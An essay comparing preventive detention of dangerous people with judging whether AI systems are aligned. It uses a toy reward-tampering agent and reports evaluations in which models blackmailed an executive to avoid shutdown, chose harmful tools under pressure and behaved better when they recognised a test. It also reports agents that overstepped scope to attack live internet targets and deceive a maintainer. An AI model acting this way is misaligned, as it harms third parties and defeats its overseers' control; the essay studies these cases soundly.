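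Robinson's proposal still needs a reason why the state may detain someone who has already served the punishment he deserved. Many people compare such detention to quarantine. Ferdinand Schoeman argued in 1979 that if the state may isolate a person with a dangerous infection, who has done nothing wrong, it might also be permitted to isolate a person likely to commit violence. Derk Pereboom, who doubts that anyone deserves blame in the sense that would justify retribution, uses the same analogy to argue for replacing punishment altogether. On his view, we may detain dangerous criminals for the same reason we may quarantine carriers, and we owe them similar consideration. The state should restrict them no more than safety requires, keep them in decent conditions and try to rehabilitate them so that they can be released.

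The quarantine analogy separates desert from danger, since nobody thinks that a quarantined traveler is being punished. But it could also justify detaining people who have never committed a crime, if a test showed that they were dangerous enough. Quarantine is also usually short, while some IPP prisoners have waited 20 years to be judged safe to release, and medical tests are often much more accurate than predictions of violence.

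A deeper objection is that detention of this kind treats a responsible person as a hazard. A disease carrier can infect people just by standing near them, whatever he decides to do, but a man who is likely to commit an assault will hurt nobody unless he chooses to. If the state locks him up because he will probably choose badly, it acts as if the choice were not his to make. It also treats him differently from everyone else, whom the law leaves free and holds to account only after they commit a crime.

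The case of Mary Mallon, an Irish-born cook in New York known as "Typhoid Mary", shows that it can be hard to separate people who are dangerous because they carry a disease from those who are dangerous because of their choices. She carried typhoid without feeling ill, and the city isolated her in 1907. It released her in 1910 after she agreed not to cook for other people. In 1915, investigators found her cooking under another name in a maternity hospital, where 25 people had caught typhoid and two had died. The city then confined her until her death in 1938. The first confinement was a quarantine, but the second relied on a prediction about what she would choose to do. The city made that prediction after giving her a chance to keep her promise, which she broke.

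Kimberly Ferzan and Alec Walen both think that a responsible person has to do something before the state may detain him as dangerous. Ferzan starts from self-defense. An attacker makes himself liable to defensive force by attacking, so you may use it without waiting for a court to convict him. In *Beyond Crime and Commitment* (2011), she argues that, similarly, a person who culpably sets out to harm others loses his right not to be stopped, even if he has not gone far enough to be guilty of a crime. What the state may then do depends on what is needed to stop him, not on how much he deserves to suffer.

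Walen argues in *A Punitive Precondition for Preventive Detention* (2011) that the state owes every responsible adult a presumption that he will obey the law. Someone convicted of a serious enough crime can lose this presumption for a time as part of his punishment, and only then may the state detain him for being dangerous.

Ferzan's and Walen's accounts differ on Georg and Hendricks. Georg has gone out with a rifle to kill someone, so on Ferzan's view the police may stop him at once, while Walen would require a conviction before any long detention based on danger alone. Hendricks is the easier case for Walen, because his crimes were serious enough that he lost the presumption. Ferzan could justify detaining him only for something he had set out to do since. Neither account would allow anyone to detain the emigrant, however sure we were that he would have served in a camp, because he did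 not set out to do any harm and no court convicted him. Under either account, Pymont would probably also have gone home long ago.

Walen's view fits many people's sense that a violent record changes what the state may do, but it has an awkward consequence. Suppose two men are equally likely to kill someone next year, and one has already served a long sentence for an earlier killing. Walen would let the state detain only that man, because he has given the state a reason to stop trusting him. Someone who cares only about next year's victims will find this unsatisfying. But the alternative is to detain people based on a forecast alone, and many of them would be harmless.

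### Laws on predicting who will commit a crime

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited using an AI system to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction relies *solely* on profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The Act's preamble states that people should be judged "on their actual behaviour", and gives nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car as examples of characteristics that should not be enough to judge someone by.

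The ban exempts tools that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. Detectives may therefore use software that helps connect a suspect to a burglary, but not software that names likely burglars from their debts and addresses. The word "solely" limits the ban, so many possible tools fall between these two cases. The Act treats other police tools for predicting whether a person will offend as high-risk, so police may use them if they meet certain standards.

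The ban protects people by limiting the evidence police can rely on, much as the act requirement does in criminal trials. It applies regardless of how accurate the predictions are. Even if a profile identified future burglars better than chance, the Act would forbid using it alone, because the people identified have not done anything.

Britain is outside the EU, so the ban does not apply there. In April 2025, the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents about a Ministry of Justice study that was first called the "homicide prediction project" and had by then been renamed "sharing data to improve risk assessment". It was meant to test whether police and government data could improve the assessment of who was likely to kill. Statewatch said that the data covered at least 100,000 people, including some without convictions, and included information about mental health, addiction and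 self-harm. The ministry denied using data on people without convictions and said that the project was for research only.

Murder is so rare that predicting it is extremely hard. Suppose that 10 out of 100,000 people with convictions would kill someone in the next few years, and that a test had 99 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity, far better than any tool in the reviews. It would flag nearly all of the 10, but also about 1,000 people who would not kill anyone, so only about 1 in 100 of those flagged would go on to kill. That probability might justify an extra visit from a probation officer, but it would hardly justify detention.

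Later British projects have been more modest or have avoided naming individuals. In July 2025, the ministry announced an AI tool to predict violence inside prisons from facts such as a prisoner's age and earlier involvement in violent incidents, so that staff could step in or move people before a fight. The next month, the government announced funding for a map to predict *where* crime is likely, which it wants working by 2030. A wrong forecast from either can still do harm, for instance if police keep stopping innocent people on a street the map has marked. But a prisoner moved to another wing loses far less than one held for another ten years, and he still has a chance to show that the forecast was wrong.

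## Whether an AI system's alignment depends on what it could do

Like a parole board, a company that builds an AI system sees it behave well under restrictions and has to predict how it will behave with more freedom. Roughly, a system is aligned if it is disposed to act as its developers or users intend. Researchers disagree about how wide a range of situations this disposition has to cover, and about whether a system can be aligned if it behaves well only because it lacks the means to do anything worse.

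### A system that values its score

Suppose a company trains an AI system to fix software bugs and records points for its work in a file on the company's server. Training leads the system to value the points, meaning that it always picks the option it expects to put the highest number in the file. A day of fixing bugs yields 10 points, while a day of idling yields 2 because customers withdraw a few bug reports anyway. So the system fixes bugs every day, and its developers are pleased with it.

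Then the developers give the system permission to edit files on the server. Altering the record earns it 50 points, so it stops fixing bugs and alters the record. Its preferences have not changed. It would have chosen 50 points over 10 before, but it had no way to get 50.

Call this system the score-seeker, and compare it with a bug-fixer, which values each bug it fixes and doesn't care about the file:

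| Option | Value to the score-seeker | Value to the bug-fixer |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the day's 10 bugs | 10 | 10 |
| Idle | 2 | 0 |
| Alter the record | 50 | 0 |
| Plant 40 easy bugs and fix them | 40 | 40 |

If the two systems can only work or idle, they behave identically, much as Otto and Greta did behind their counters. Once they can edit the record, only the score-seeker misbehaves. But the bug-fixer isn't quite what the company wanted either, because it will start planting bugs as soon as it can change the software unchecked.

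The system's conduct depends on its skill as well as its permissions. Suppose an attempt to alter the record can fail, in which case a monitor sets the day's score to zero. The expected score from trying is then 50 times the chance of success, which exceeds the 10 points from fixing bugs once that chance is above 20 percent. A score-seeker with a 15 percent chance expects 7.5 points from trying, so it goes on fixing bugs. With a 25 percent chance it expects 12.5, so it tries every day. Someone who saw only its conduct might mistake a slight improvement in its hacking for a collapse in its values.

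In his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests thinking of power partly as the number of options an agent has. An agent with more options is more likely to have one that leads to something it prefers. Suppose, for illustration, that each option has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one that a system would prefer to its work and its developers would hate. A system with 10 options then has about a 1 percent chance of having at least one such option, and a system with 1,000 options has about a 63 percent chance.

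### If it could do anything

Eliezer Yudkowsky sets the strictest standard in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, a wiki entry last revised in 2016. He asks whether a system would still be safe if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome just by choosing it. The score-seeker fails, since it would seize the record and perhaps get rid of anyone who could change it back. The bug-fixer fails too, because it would fill the world with faulty software. A system could pass without perfect values by noticing that it had gained a new power and stopping until its programmers approved.

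Yudkowsky's test doesn't assume that anyone will build an omnipotent system. He argues that if NASA found that its code would crash and blow up a rocket's engines when four planets lined up, the engineers would fix it even if the planets weren't due to line up for a century, because the crash would reveal a more general mistake. He also thinks people are bad at judging what an advanced system can't do, so its safety shouldn't depend on their guesses. A pause button, for example, is useful only if someone can press it in time. He accepts such precautions as a second line of defense in case the design fails.

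The analogy suits the score-seeker, because its readiness to alter the record exposes a general mistake in what it values. It is less convincing for a system that would behave well in every situation a machine could physically be in. Carlsmith also doubts that the question always has an answer, since he doesn't think there is a single "omnipotent Joe" to ask about. "If he had stayed in Germany" raises the same problem, but less severely, because there are fewer ways to stay in Germany than to become omnipotent. Carlsmith would rather ask what a system would do after a particular process of improvement, such as a certain kind of retraining.

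### Every possible input, or only the actual ones

Carlsmith counts behavior as misaligned only if it is unintended and comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a stock isn't misaligned, since it was trying to make money. But imagine a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns, with objectives that lead it to cut off one of them during a certain kind of storm. That would be misaligned behavior, and Carlsmith has two standards for it:

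- A system is **fully aligned** if it would not behave in a misaligned way on any input that is physically possible.
- It is **practically aligned** if it does not behave in a misaligned way on any input it will in fact receive.

A grid system that would misbehave only in a storm is practically but not fully aligned if the storm never comes, because full alignment also covers inputs the system never receives. An input is information that reaches the system through the channels its designers intended, so tampering with its internals doesn't count. Carlsmith compares this to a soldier's loyalty, which doesn't have to survive brain surgery.

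The score-seeker is practically aligned as long as nobody gives it a way to edit the record. It isn't fully aligned if some message, such as one containing the server's password, would lead it to break in. Carlsmith thinks practical alignment is what people ultimately care about, but that it is a red flag if a system would harm them in some physically possible situation.

Carlsmith holds the system's actual capabilities fixed, so even full alignment depends on ability. A score-seeker too simple to form a plan for altering its record, no matter what anyone told it, would count as fully aligned. This result is strange if alignment describes what a system wants, but sensible for someone deciding whether to switch on the present version. Carlsmith treats the danger that a later upgrade will make the system misaligned as a separate problem.

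Full alignment is also very hard to establish. Gerrit Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof by Ayushi Agarwal that no finite set of observations is generally enough to certify such a property over an unlimited range of inputs. This is a worst-case result, and Großmann grants that people may be able to verify narrow goals under restricted conditions.

### What the system is trying to do

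In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed that a system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do, however competent it is. He gave much the same definition on the podcast AXRP (2021), under the name intent alignment. Carlsmith explains that the system must have some idea of what the person wants and act on that idea, so wanting the same things as the person isn't enough. A system that buys apples because it wrongly thinks its owner likes them is aligned, while a system that simply likes apples isn't, even if its owner likes them too.

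Suppose the company only ever lets the score-seeker and the bug-fixer work or idle. The four standards then give these verdicts:

| Standard | Score-seeker | Bug-fixer |
|---|---|---|
| Omnipotence test | Fails, because it would seize the record | Fails, because it would plant bugs |
| Full alignment | Fails if any message could lead it to alter the record | Fails if any message could lead it to plant bugs |
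| Practical alignment | Passes | Passes |
| Christiano's definition | Fails, because it is trying to get points | Fails, because it wants fixed bugs whether or not anyone else does |

Whether Christiano's definition makes the score-seeker misaligned from the start, whatever its options, depends on what "trying" means. The score-seeker tries to fix bugs in order to get points, just as a man who works only for his wages still tries to do what his employer wants. If that counts as trying, the score-seeker is aligned until it finds a better source of points. To avoid this conclusion, we have to ask what the system is *ultimately* trying to do, and we can't learn anything about that from its conduct while it can only work or idle.

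The definition is more useful for separating misunderstanding from disregard. Großmann quotes one of the OpenAI agents involved in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The agent noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but still concluded that the agents should continue, so misunderstanding what people wanted can't be the whole explanation.

Many researchers don't separate alignment from competence. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, find three competing meanings of "alignment" in the literature. Under the first, a system is aligned if it reliably does the task people give it, so any improvement at the task makes it more aligned. Under the second, a system is misaligned if its use creates or worsens bad social trends. The third concerns whether a powerful system would steer the world toward outcomes people don't want, in which case greater competence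 can make things worse. For example, making a language model state fewer falsehoods improves it as a tool, but might also make a model with bad aims better at pursuing them. So two researchers can agree on everything a system does but disagree about whether an upgrade made it more aligned.

### The man and the vacation home

Most people would probably fail the omnipotence test, since even the ring of Gyges might corrupt them. Yet nobody refuses to hire an accountant because he would become a tyrant if he were all-powerful. We trust people who behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and it seems odd to demand so much more of an AI system.

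Alex Turner gives a reason for not demanding it in *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022). He thinks of values as influences on decisions, each of which operates in certain contexts. They needn't work well in every context. Turner describes a man who is kind and considerate except at one vacation home, where he becomes angry and abusive toward his wife. If the man knows this about himself, and isn't already at the house, he will stay away from it and try to get rid of the anger. His good values protect him from the situation in which they would fail. (Hanna's Jimmy, who avoids driving past the McDonald's, does the same thing on a smaller scale.)

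Turner also contrasts two children. One cares about working hard, and the other cares about his mother's *judgment* that he is working hard. The second child's mother needs to be impossible to fool, however clever he becomes, because he is always looking for ways to fool her. The first child has no reason to look for any. The score-seeker resembles the second child, so Turner's argument doesn't excuse it.

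The bug-fixer is a harder case for Turner. It cares about the work itself, or something close to it, and has no interest in fooling anyone. But planting bugs doesn't undermine what it values, so it has no reason to avoid chances to do so. The man in Turner's example stays away from the house because what he does there conflicts with his other values. A system whose values are slightly wrong may have no other values that conflict with the result.

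Scale also makes the human standard too lenient for AI systems. Suppose an agent acts badly in one situation in a million. A person who makes 50 decisions a day would act badly about once in 55 years, while an AI system that handles 100 million requests a day would do so about 100 times a day. Großmann makes the general point that even a very small failure rate produces many failures when people use a system millions of times. Some of those people will also look for inputs that make it fail, whereas few people try to get Turner's man back to the house.

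### When remote options come within reach

The best reply to Turner is that an AI system's options are likely to expand more than a person's. An accountant's options at 50 are much like his options at 30, so what he would do with unlimited power hardly matters. But developers keep making AI systems more capable and giving them new tools, so an option that is out of the question for this year's version may be routine for the next. As in the score-seeker example, an increase from a 15 to a 25 percent chance of success can be enough to change what a system does. Großmann describes a similar threshold among human users, where a group of hackers would give up on an unfamiliar system without AI but succeed with a little permissible help from one.

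This reply justifies looking beyond the options a system has today to those it might have before anyone next examines it, with some margin for error, but it doesn't justify testing how a system would behave if it were omnipotent. Carlsmith takes roughly this position in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, a more recent essay written while he was working at Anthropic. He argues that a system's values need to withstand only the degree of optimization that a system of its ability will apply to them, and that they have to lead to safe behavior "on the inputs that matter in practice".

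He adds that it helps if the system isn't trying to maximize anything. Yudkowsky has argued that we couldn't even build a system that fills the world with paperclips, because its search would end at strange borderline objects that it counts as paperclips but we don't. A system that treats honesty as a limit on its conduct, rather than something to maximize, has less reason to look for borderline cases. Its idea of honesty could then differ a little from ours and still lead it to act honestly in the cases that matter.

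Carlsmith's standard is easier to meet than Yudkowsky's, but it relies on developers accurately estimating what their system can do. If they think the score-seeker has a 15 percent chance of altering the record undetected when the real chance is 25 percent, they will approve a system that starts cheating at once.

### Aligned with respect to which options

Marzieh Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, treats alignment as a lasting disposition. Two systems can give the same approved answers during evaluation, one because it responds to the relevant values and the other because it responds to signs that it is being evaluated. Zare therefore requires a value to be "counterfactually robust", meaning that it should keep guiding the system's behavior when surface details change and nobody is there to approve.

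This rules out many kinds of false good behavior, but a durable disposition isn't necessarily a good one. The score-seeker's attachment to points would survive any change of users, wording or supervision. Zare acknowledges that a vicious disposition can be at least as stable as a virtuous one. She also requires good conduct only across a "relevant" range of contexts, so someone still has to decide which contexts are relevant.

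Großmann thinks such problems show that alignment isn't well defined. He points out that a misaligned system may do no harm and an aligned one may do a great deal, so we can't tell from harm alone whether a system was misaligned. Alignment can also depend on facts outside the system. In one of his examples, an AI helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target, which seems harmless. But if a new pathogen relies on a closely related binding interaction, people may no longer want the AI to help, even though its preferences and abilities haven't changed.

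These are good reasons to distrust a company that simply announces that its system is aligned, but weaker reasons to give up the concept of alignment. "Fragile" has similar problems, since a glass that survives a fall onto carpet may not survive one onto stone, and people manage by saying which fall they mean. A claim about alignment can likewise specify which options the system has. The company could say, for example, that its system acts as intended on ordinary customers' requests when it can read files but not edit them. That claim may be true of the score-seeker, and it makes clear to the company that the evidence does not cover what the system would do with permission to edit.

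### Whether ability reveals a preference or changes it

The score-seeker's preferences stay fixed while its options grow, so the new option reveals a preference it already had. But developers often make a system more capable by training it further, which can also change what it values. Carlsmith warns designers about this in his report. The emigrant's story had the same two versions. In one, he was already willing to serve when he sailed, and in the other, propaganda would have changed him.

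Developers can sometimes find out whether an upgrade changed an AI system's values or only let it act on a preference it already had. They can keep a copy of the old version and give it the new permission without retraining it. If the old copy alters the record, the preference was there before the upgrade. If only the retrained version alters it, the upgrade may have changed what the system values. The old copy might also leave the record alone because it lacks the skill to alter it, so the developers would have to make altering the record easy for both versions. Nobody could run this test on the emigrant, because it would require a copy of him as he was when he sailed in 1930.

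The answer affects what the developers should repair. If the system had the preference before the upgrade, they have to fix the original training, and any other system that came out of it may have the same preference. If the upgrade created the preference, they can return to the earlier version and upgrade it differently.

Some cases fit neither description. Carlsmith points out that new abilities bring decisions to which nobody has applied the relevant concepts. A system that avoids manipulating people might at first be poor at predicting how they will react, but later be able to predict that a user will say yes to one phrasing of a question and no to another. Any phrasing it chooses then steers the answer, and asking the user which phrasing to use doesn't avoid the problem. The system's aversion to manipulation may be unchanged, but that aversion was never specific enough to cover this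 case. Carlsmith suspects that there may be no objectively correct way to extend such a concept, and that people will still care a great deal about how the system extends it.

### Where the comparison with the emigrant fails

The company needs to know what the score-seeker will do next, but it doesn't need to decide whether the system deserves blame. Zare notes that even a stable disposition in an artificial system would not by itself show that the system deserved praise or blame. Peter Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that predicting what AI systems will do is a more fundamental problem for safety than aligning them, and that this problem may have no solution if the systems are more intelligent than we are. They may be asking for too much detail. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, didn't foresee its every move, but they had good reason to expect it to play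 well.

The comparative control principle doesn't apply either, because no one's guilt is being judged. It isn't unfair to trust the score-seeker on a server where it can't edit the record and distrust an identical copy on a server where it can.

Developers also have far more influence over an AI system than anyone in Buenos Aires had over the emigrant. His neighbors there neither formed his character nor decided which country he lived in. The company chose the training that made the score-seeker value points and chose to let it edit files. Carlsmith uses this difference to separate safety work into control, which influences the options a system has, and alignment, which influences which of those options it is motivated to pursue. In another essay, *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, he is willing to call the problem solved even if people only ever control superintelligent systems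 and get useful work out of them, and the systems never come to share human values.

Restricting a system's options is also easier to defend than preventive detention. The objection that detention treats a responsible person as a hazard is weak when applied to removing a program's permission to edit a file. It could be stronger if some AI systems have interests of their own, and Carlsmith mentions in his report that the capacities that make a system dangerous, such as planning, may come with properties that give it a moral claim on us.

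The company can therefore retrain the score-seeker to care about working software or move the record to a server that the system can't reach. Moving the record is much cheaper, but it will work only until somebody restores the permission or the score-seeker finds another way in.

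## Testing what AI models would do given the chance

Before the company lets the score-seeker edit files again, it can find out what the system would do with that permission. It can put a copy on a server that holds only a dummy record and see whether the copy alters the record. It can also repeat the test a thousand times with fresh copies that remember nothing, which Milgram could not do with his participants. If 30 percent of the copies alter the record, the figure describes the system itself, because the copies are not a mixture of honest and dishonest individuals.

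Asking a system what it would do is easier than testing it, but less informative. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared what 25 language models reported about their own values with the advice they gave in about 2,300 everyday dilemmas. The self-reports predicted the advice poorly. For example, models often endorsed thinking before acting but then recommended impulsive actions. The Cornell students who expected to buy daffodils also predicted their own behavior poorly.

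### A curve instead of a score

Most tests of AI models produce a single number, such as the share of math problems a model solves. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue that such a number doesn't measure the model's ability. They compare it to testing the temperature of tea with a piece of chocolate, two people's hands and several tubes of unknown liquid, getting five positive results out of eight, and concluding that the tea's temperature is 62.5 percent.

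They propose treating both abilities and inclinations as dispositions, and write them in the same form:

p(v | π, θ)

Here v is a behavior, π represents features of the situation, and θ represents properties of the system. The expression is the probability that the system shows that behavior in that situation. In these terms, a glass's fragility is how its chance of breaking rises with the force of the blow.

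A capability is a disposition whose probability varies with the difficulty of the task, such as the number of digits in a multiplication, while the probability of a propensity varies with incentives, such as what the system stands to gain or whether anyone seems to be watching. A model might be perfectly able to write a blackmail letter but very unlikely to do so.

Measuring either kind takes three steps:

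1. Form a hypothesis about which features of the situation cause the behavior.
2. Define those features and put them on a scale without using the system's own results. Otherwise "difficult" would just mean "whatever this system gets wrong".
3. Keep the system the same, vary the features, and record how the probability changes.

Voudouris and colleagues add that testers first have to decide whether they are measuring a model alone or together with its safety filters. A model with filters is like a fragile glass in a protective box. Someone shipping the glass cares how the glass and box hold up together, but someone who worries that the filters might fail also needs to know how the model behaves without them.

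Voudouris and colleagues give a toy illustration, which they have not run, of how to test for honesty under pressure. The behavior they would count is giving out procedural advice that the system is supposed to withhold, which is closer to disobedience than to lying. Testers would vary how strongly the user justifies the request on moral grounds, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether anything suggests monitoring. Four levels of justification, four of urgency and two of monitoring would give 32 kinds of situation, or 3,200 runs if each were repeated 100 times. Testers might find, for example, that a strong moral justification makes a difference only when nobody seems to be watching.

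The usual way of testing for bad behavior is red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into misbehaving. Voudouris and colleagues complain that this yields anecdotes rather than measurements, because it covers a few situations that somebody thought of. It can't separate a model that misbehaves only under contrived provocation from one that would misbehave in many ordinary situations. Suppose two models misbehave at these rates (the numbers are invented):

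| Incentive to misbehave | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10% |
| Mild | 0% | 10% |
| Moderate | 0% | 10% |
| Strong | 0% | 10% |
| Extreme | 50% | 10% |

A red team that tests only extreme incentives will conclude that Model A is far worse. A benchmark that averages the five levels will give both models 10 percent. A company couldn't learn from either result that Model A is the better choice for work where the model will face strong incentives at most.

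Still, red-teaming is the right method for some questions, such as whether a system is fully aligned in Carlsmith's sense. One failure is enough to show that it isn't, however strange the input.

A harder problem for the proposal is how to measure incentives. Testers can count digits, but the size of an incentive depends on what the system values. A chance to edit the record is a large incentive for the score-seeker and none for the bug-fixer. The second step requires testers to rank situations by temptation before they see how the system behaves, and they can't do that reliably if they don't know what it values. Voudouris and colleagues admit that there is no mature theory of these matters, but they point out that early thermometry made progress with a mistaken theory of heat.

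### Giving models the means

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested whether models would use dangerous abilities if they had them. Each model was given software tools that imitated these abilities, so it didn't matter whether the model could have done the dangerous thing unaided. The 979 scenarios covered hacking, biological and chemical hazards, and AI systems spreading copies of themselves. In each scenario, the model had a job to do and two tools to choose from. The instructions said that either tool would finish the job, but warned against the harmful one and described the damage it would cause.

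The safe tool then returned an error every time. The model received up to 12 increasingly insistent messages from increasingly senior people, similar to Milgram's prods. The run ended when the model used the harmful tool or the messages ran out. Sehwag and colleagues tried six kinds of pressure on each scenario, including shortages of time and money, for a total of 5,874 tests.

Models chose the harmful tool much more often under pressure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 79.0 percent, and OpenAI's o3 scored lowest. The most revealing result may be that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8 percent when the harmful tool had an alarming name and 59.3 percent when it had a bland one, although the tool and the warnings were otherwise identical. The model seems to have been avoiding alarming words as much as harmful consequences. Testers who varied only obvious incentives, such as rewards and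 threats, would have missed this effect.

A model can score high on a test like this without a strong inclination to give in. If it had an independent 12 percent chance of giving in to each of 12 messages, it would give in at least once about 78 percent of the time.

Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, gave 16 models from several companies access to email at fictional firms. In the best-known scenario, the model learns from the emails that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent. Anthropic wrote that models from every major provider it tested showed at least some willingness to do harm (reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). At the time, it knew of no such case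 in real use.

Critics object that these scenarios are contrived. The emails contain both a threat to the model and a means of countering it, and in *PropensityBench* the model can finish the task only by forbidden means. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, makes a broader complaint. It compares research on scheming AI with the 1970s attempts to teach apes language, which relied too much on striking anecdotes.

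The objection is a good reason not to read 96 percent as a forecast of what happens in offices. The result is still meaningful, since a broken tool and an impatient boss are plausible, and a test under extreme conditions still measures how models behave in those conditions. But companies have since replaced most of the models in both studies, so the rates are weak evidence about the ones people use now.

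### Nineteen actions on the live internet

In July 2026, some newer models misbehaved in a test that was not designed to tempt them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking exercise on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it had deliberately switched off the filters that normally block hacking and left internet access on so that the agents could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went outside the exercise and took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

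| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These counts give rates of about 21 percent of runs for Mythos 5 and 3 percent for Sol, but the rates are poor estimates of how prone each model is to this behavior. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behavior is in other conditions.

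The agents may also have misunderstood what they were allowed to do. According to OpenAI's account of the test, the instructions listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. This omission might excuse an agent for visiting a website, but it is hard to see how it could explain inventing people to deceive a stranger.

AISI thinks the difficulty of the task contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its scope, though agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. This complicates the distinction between difficulty and incentive, because making the permitted route harder tests the agent's ability at the permitted task but also gives it more reason to try a forbidden route. Voudouris and colleagues call capabilities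 and propensities conceptually independent, which seems right, but changing one feature of a situation will often affect both.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organization disclosed similar incidents the same day.

### Inclination and skill in the same number

AISI then built a simulation in which no live system was at risk, and published the results on September 28, 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, again without its hacking filters, completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still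 occasionally carried out such attacks.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the other two models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission is less reassuring in an agent that will accept almost any answer as a yes.

The percentages count completed attacks, so they depend on both how often a model tries and how often it succeeds. Suppose Astra and Sol each tried in 40 percent of runs, and Astra succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts and Sol in 16 percent. Astra would then complete attacks in about 29 percent of runs and Sol in about 6 percent, even though they were equally inclined to attack. AISI also found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned activities at a higher rate than the older models, so skill may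 not fully explain the difference in completed attacks.

Astra is certainly more skilled than Sol. In December 2026, AISI reported on a harder simulated network that the models had permission to attack, so the test measured only ability. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while Sol failed every time. AISI kept the internet off throughout. The result also has limits. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that no security staff were defending the network and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

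One study has tried to separate ability from a kind of alignment statistically. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, gave 14 models vague requests and checked whether they could work out, by talking to a simulated user, which of 15 possible tasks the user had in mind. (A POMDP is a mathematical model of acting on incomplete information.) With the vaguest requests, the models picked the right task only 22 to 32 percent of the time on average, depending on the field. Dai and colleagues then asked how far the differences between models reflected their ability to do the tasks once someone had spelled them out:

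| Field | Share of variation explained by capability | Share explained by a component unrelated to capability |
|---|---|---|
| Professional work | 43% | 39% |
| Coding | 50% | 39% |

All 14 models scored between 81 and 88 percent on fully specified shopping tasks, but their scores for identifying what the user wanted ranged from 0.28 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model's ability to carry out a task is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will carry out the right one. With only 14 models, the exact shares are uncertain, and the evidence for the separate component is weaker in professional work than in coding.

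But "alignment" here means finding out what the user wants, not caring about it, so the separate component may well be another skill. On Christiano's definition, a model that tries to help and guesses wrong is still aligned. When Dai and colleagues gave the models transcripts of human assistants talking with the simulated user, their median success rate in one shopping test rose from about 25 to 49.5 percent, so they mostly lacked skill at asking questions. *PropensityBench* comes closer to testing values, and Sehwag and colleagues also found there that a model's general ability had little to do with how often it chose the harmful tool.

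### Two rankings of the same models

OpenAI's tests rank Astra and Sol the other way round. In its system card, the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI calls Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many of the more serious warnings as Sol. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to take destructive or unauthorized actions in browsing and office work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's claim that Sol went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time in one test, compared with 0 percent for Astra.

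OpenAI has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but both sets of results could be correct. Ruth gives in to fewer temptations than Paul overall, but she gives in to three kinds that he resists. Similarly, Astra might keep to its limits better than Sol in ordinary work but worse in a hard hacking task with no human supervising.

Which model misbehaves less overall then depends on how often each situation comes up. Suppose Sol oversteps in 1 percent of ordinary tasks and Astra in 0.5 percent (both figures are invented), and that both behave as AISI found in tasks like its simulation. Astra would overstep less often overall unless more than about 2 percent of all tasks resembled the simulation. This count also treats an unauthorized file deletion as equal to an attack on software that thousands of people use. A buyer who wants a coding assistant and a government worried about hacking could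 therefore reasonably disagree about which model is safer.

### When a model recognizes a test

A model that behaves well because it has recognized a test is like the cruel guard whose supervisor is watching. Recognizing the test masks its disposition to behave badly, so the test records good behavior that would disappear in real use. Like the guard's fear of losing his job, this mask is partly internal, because it depends on the model's view of its situation.

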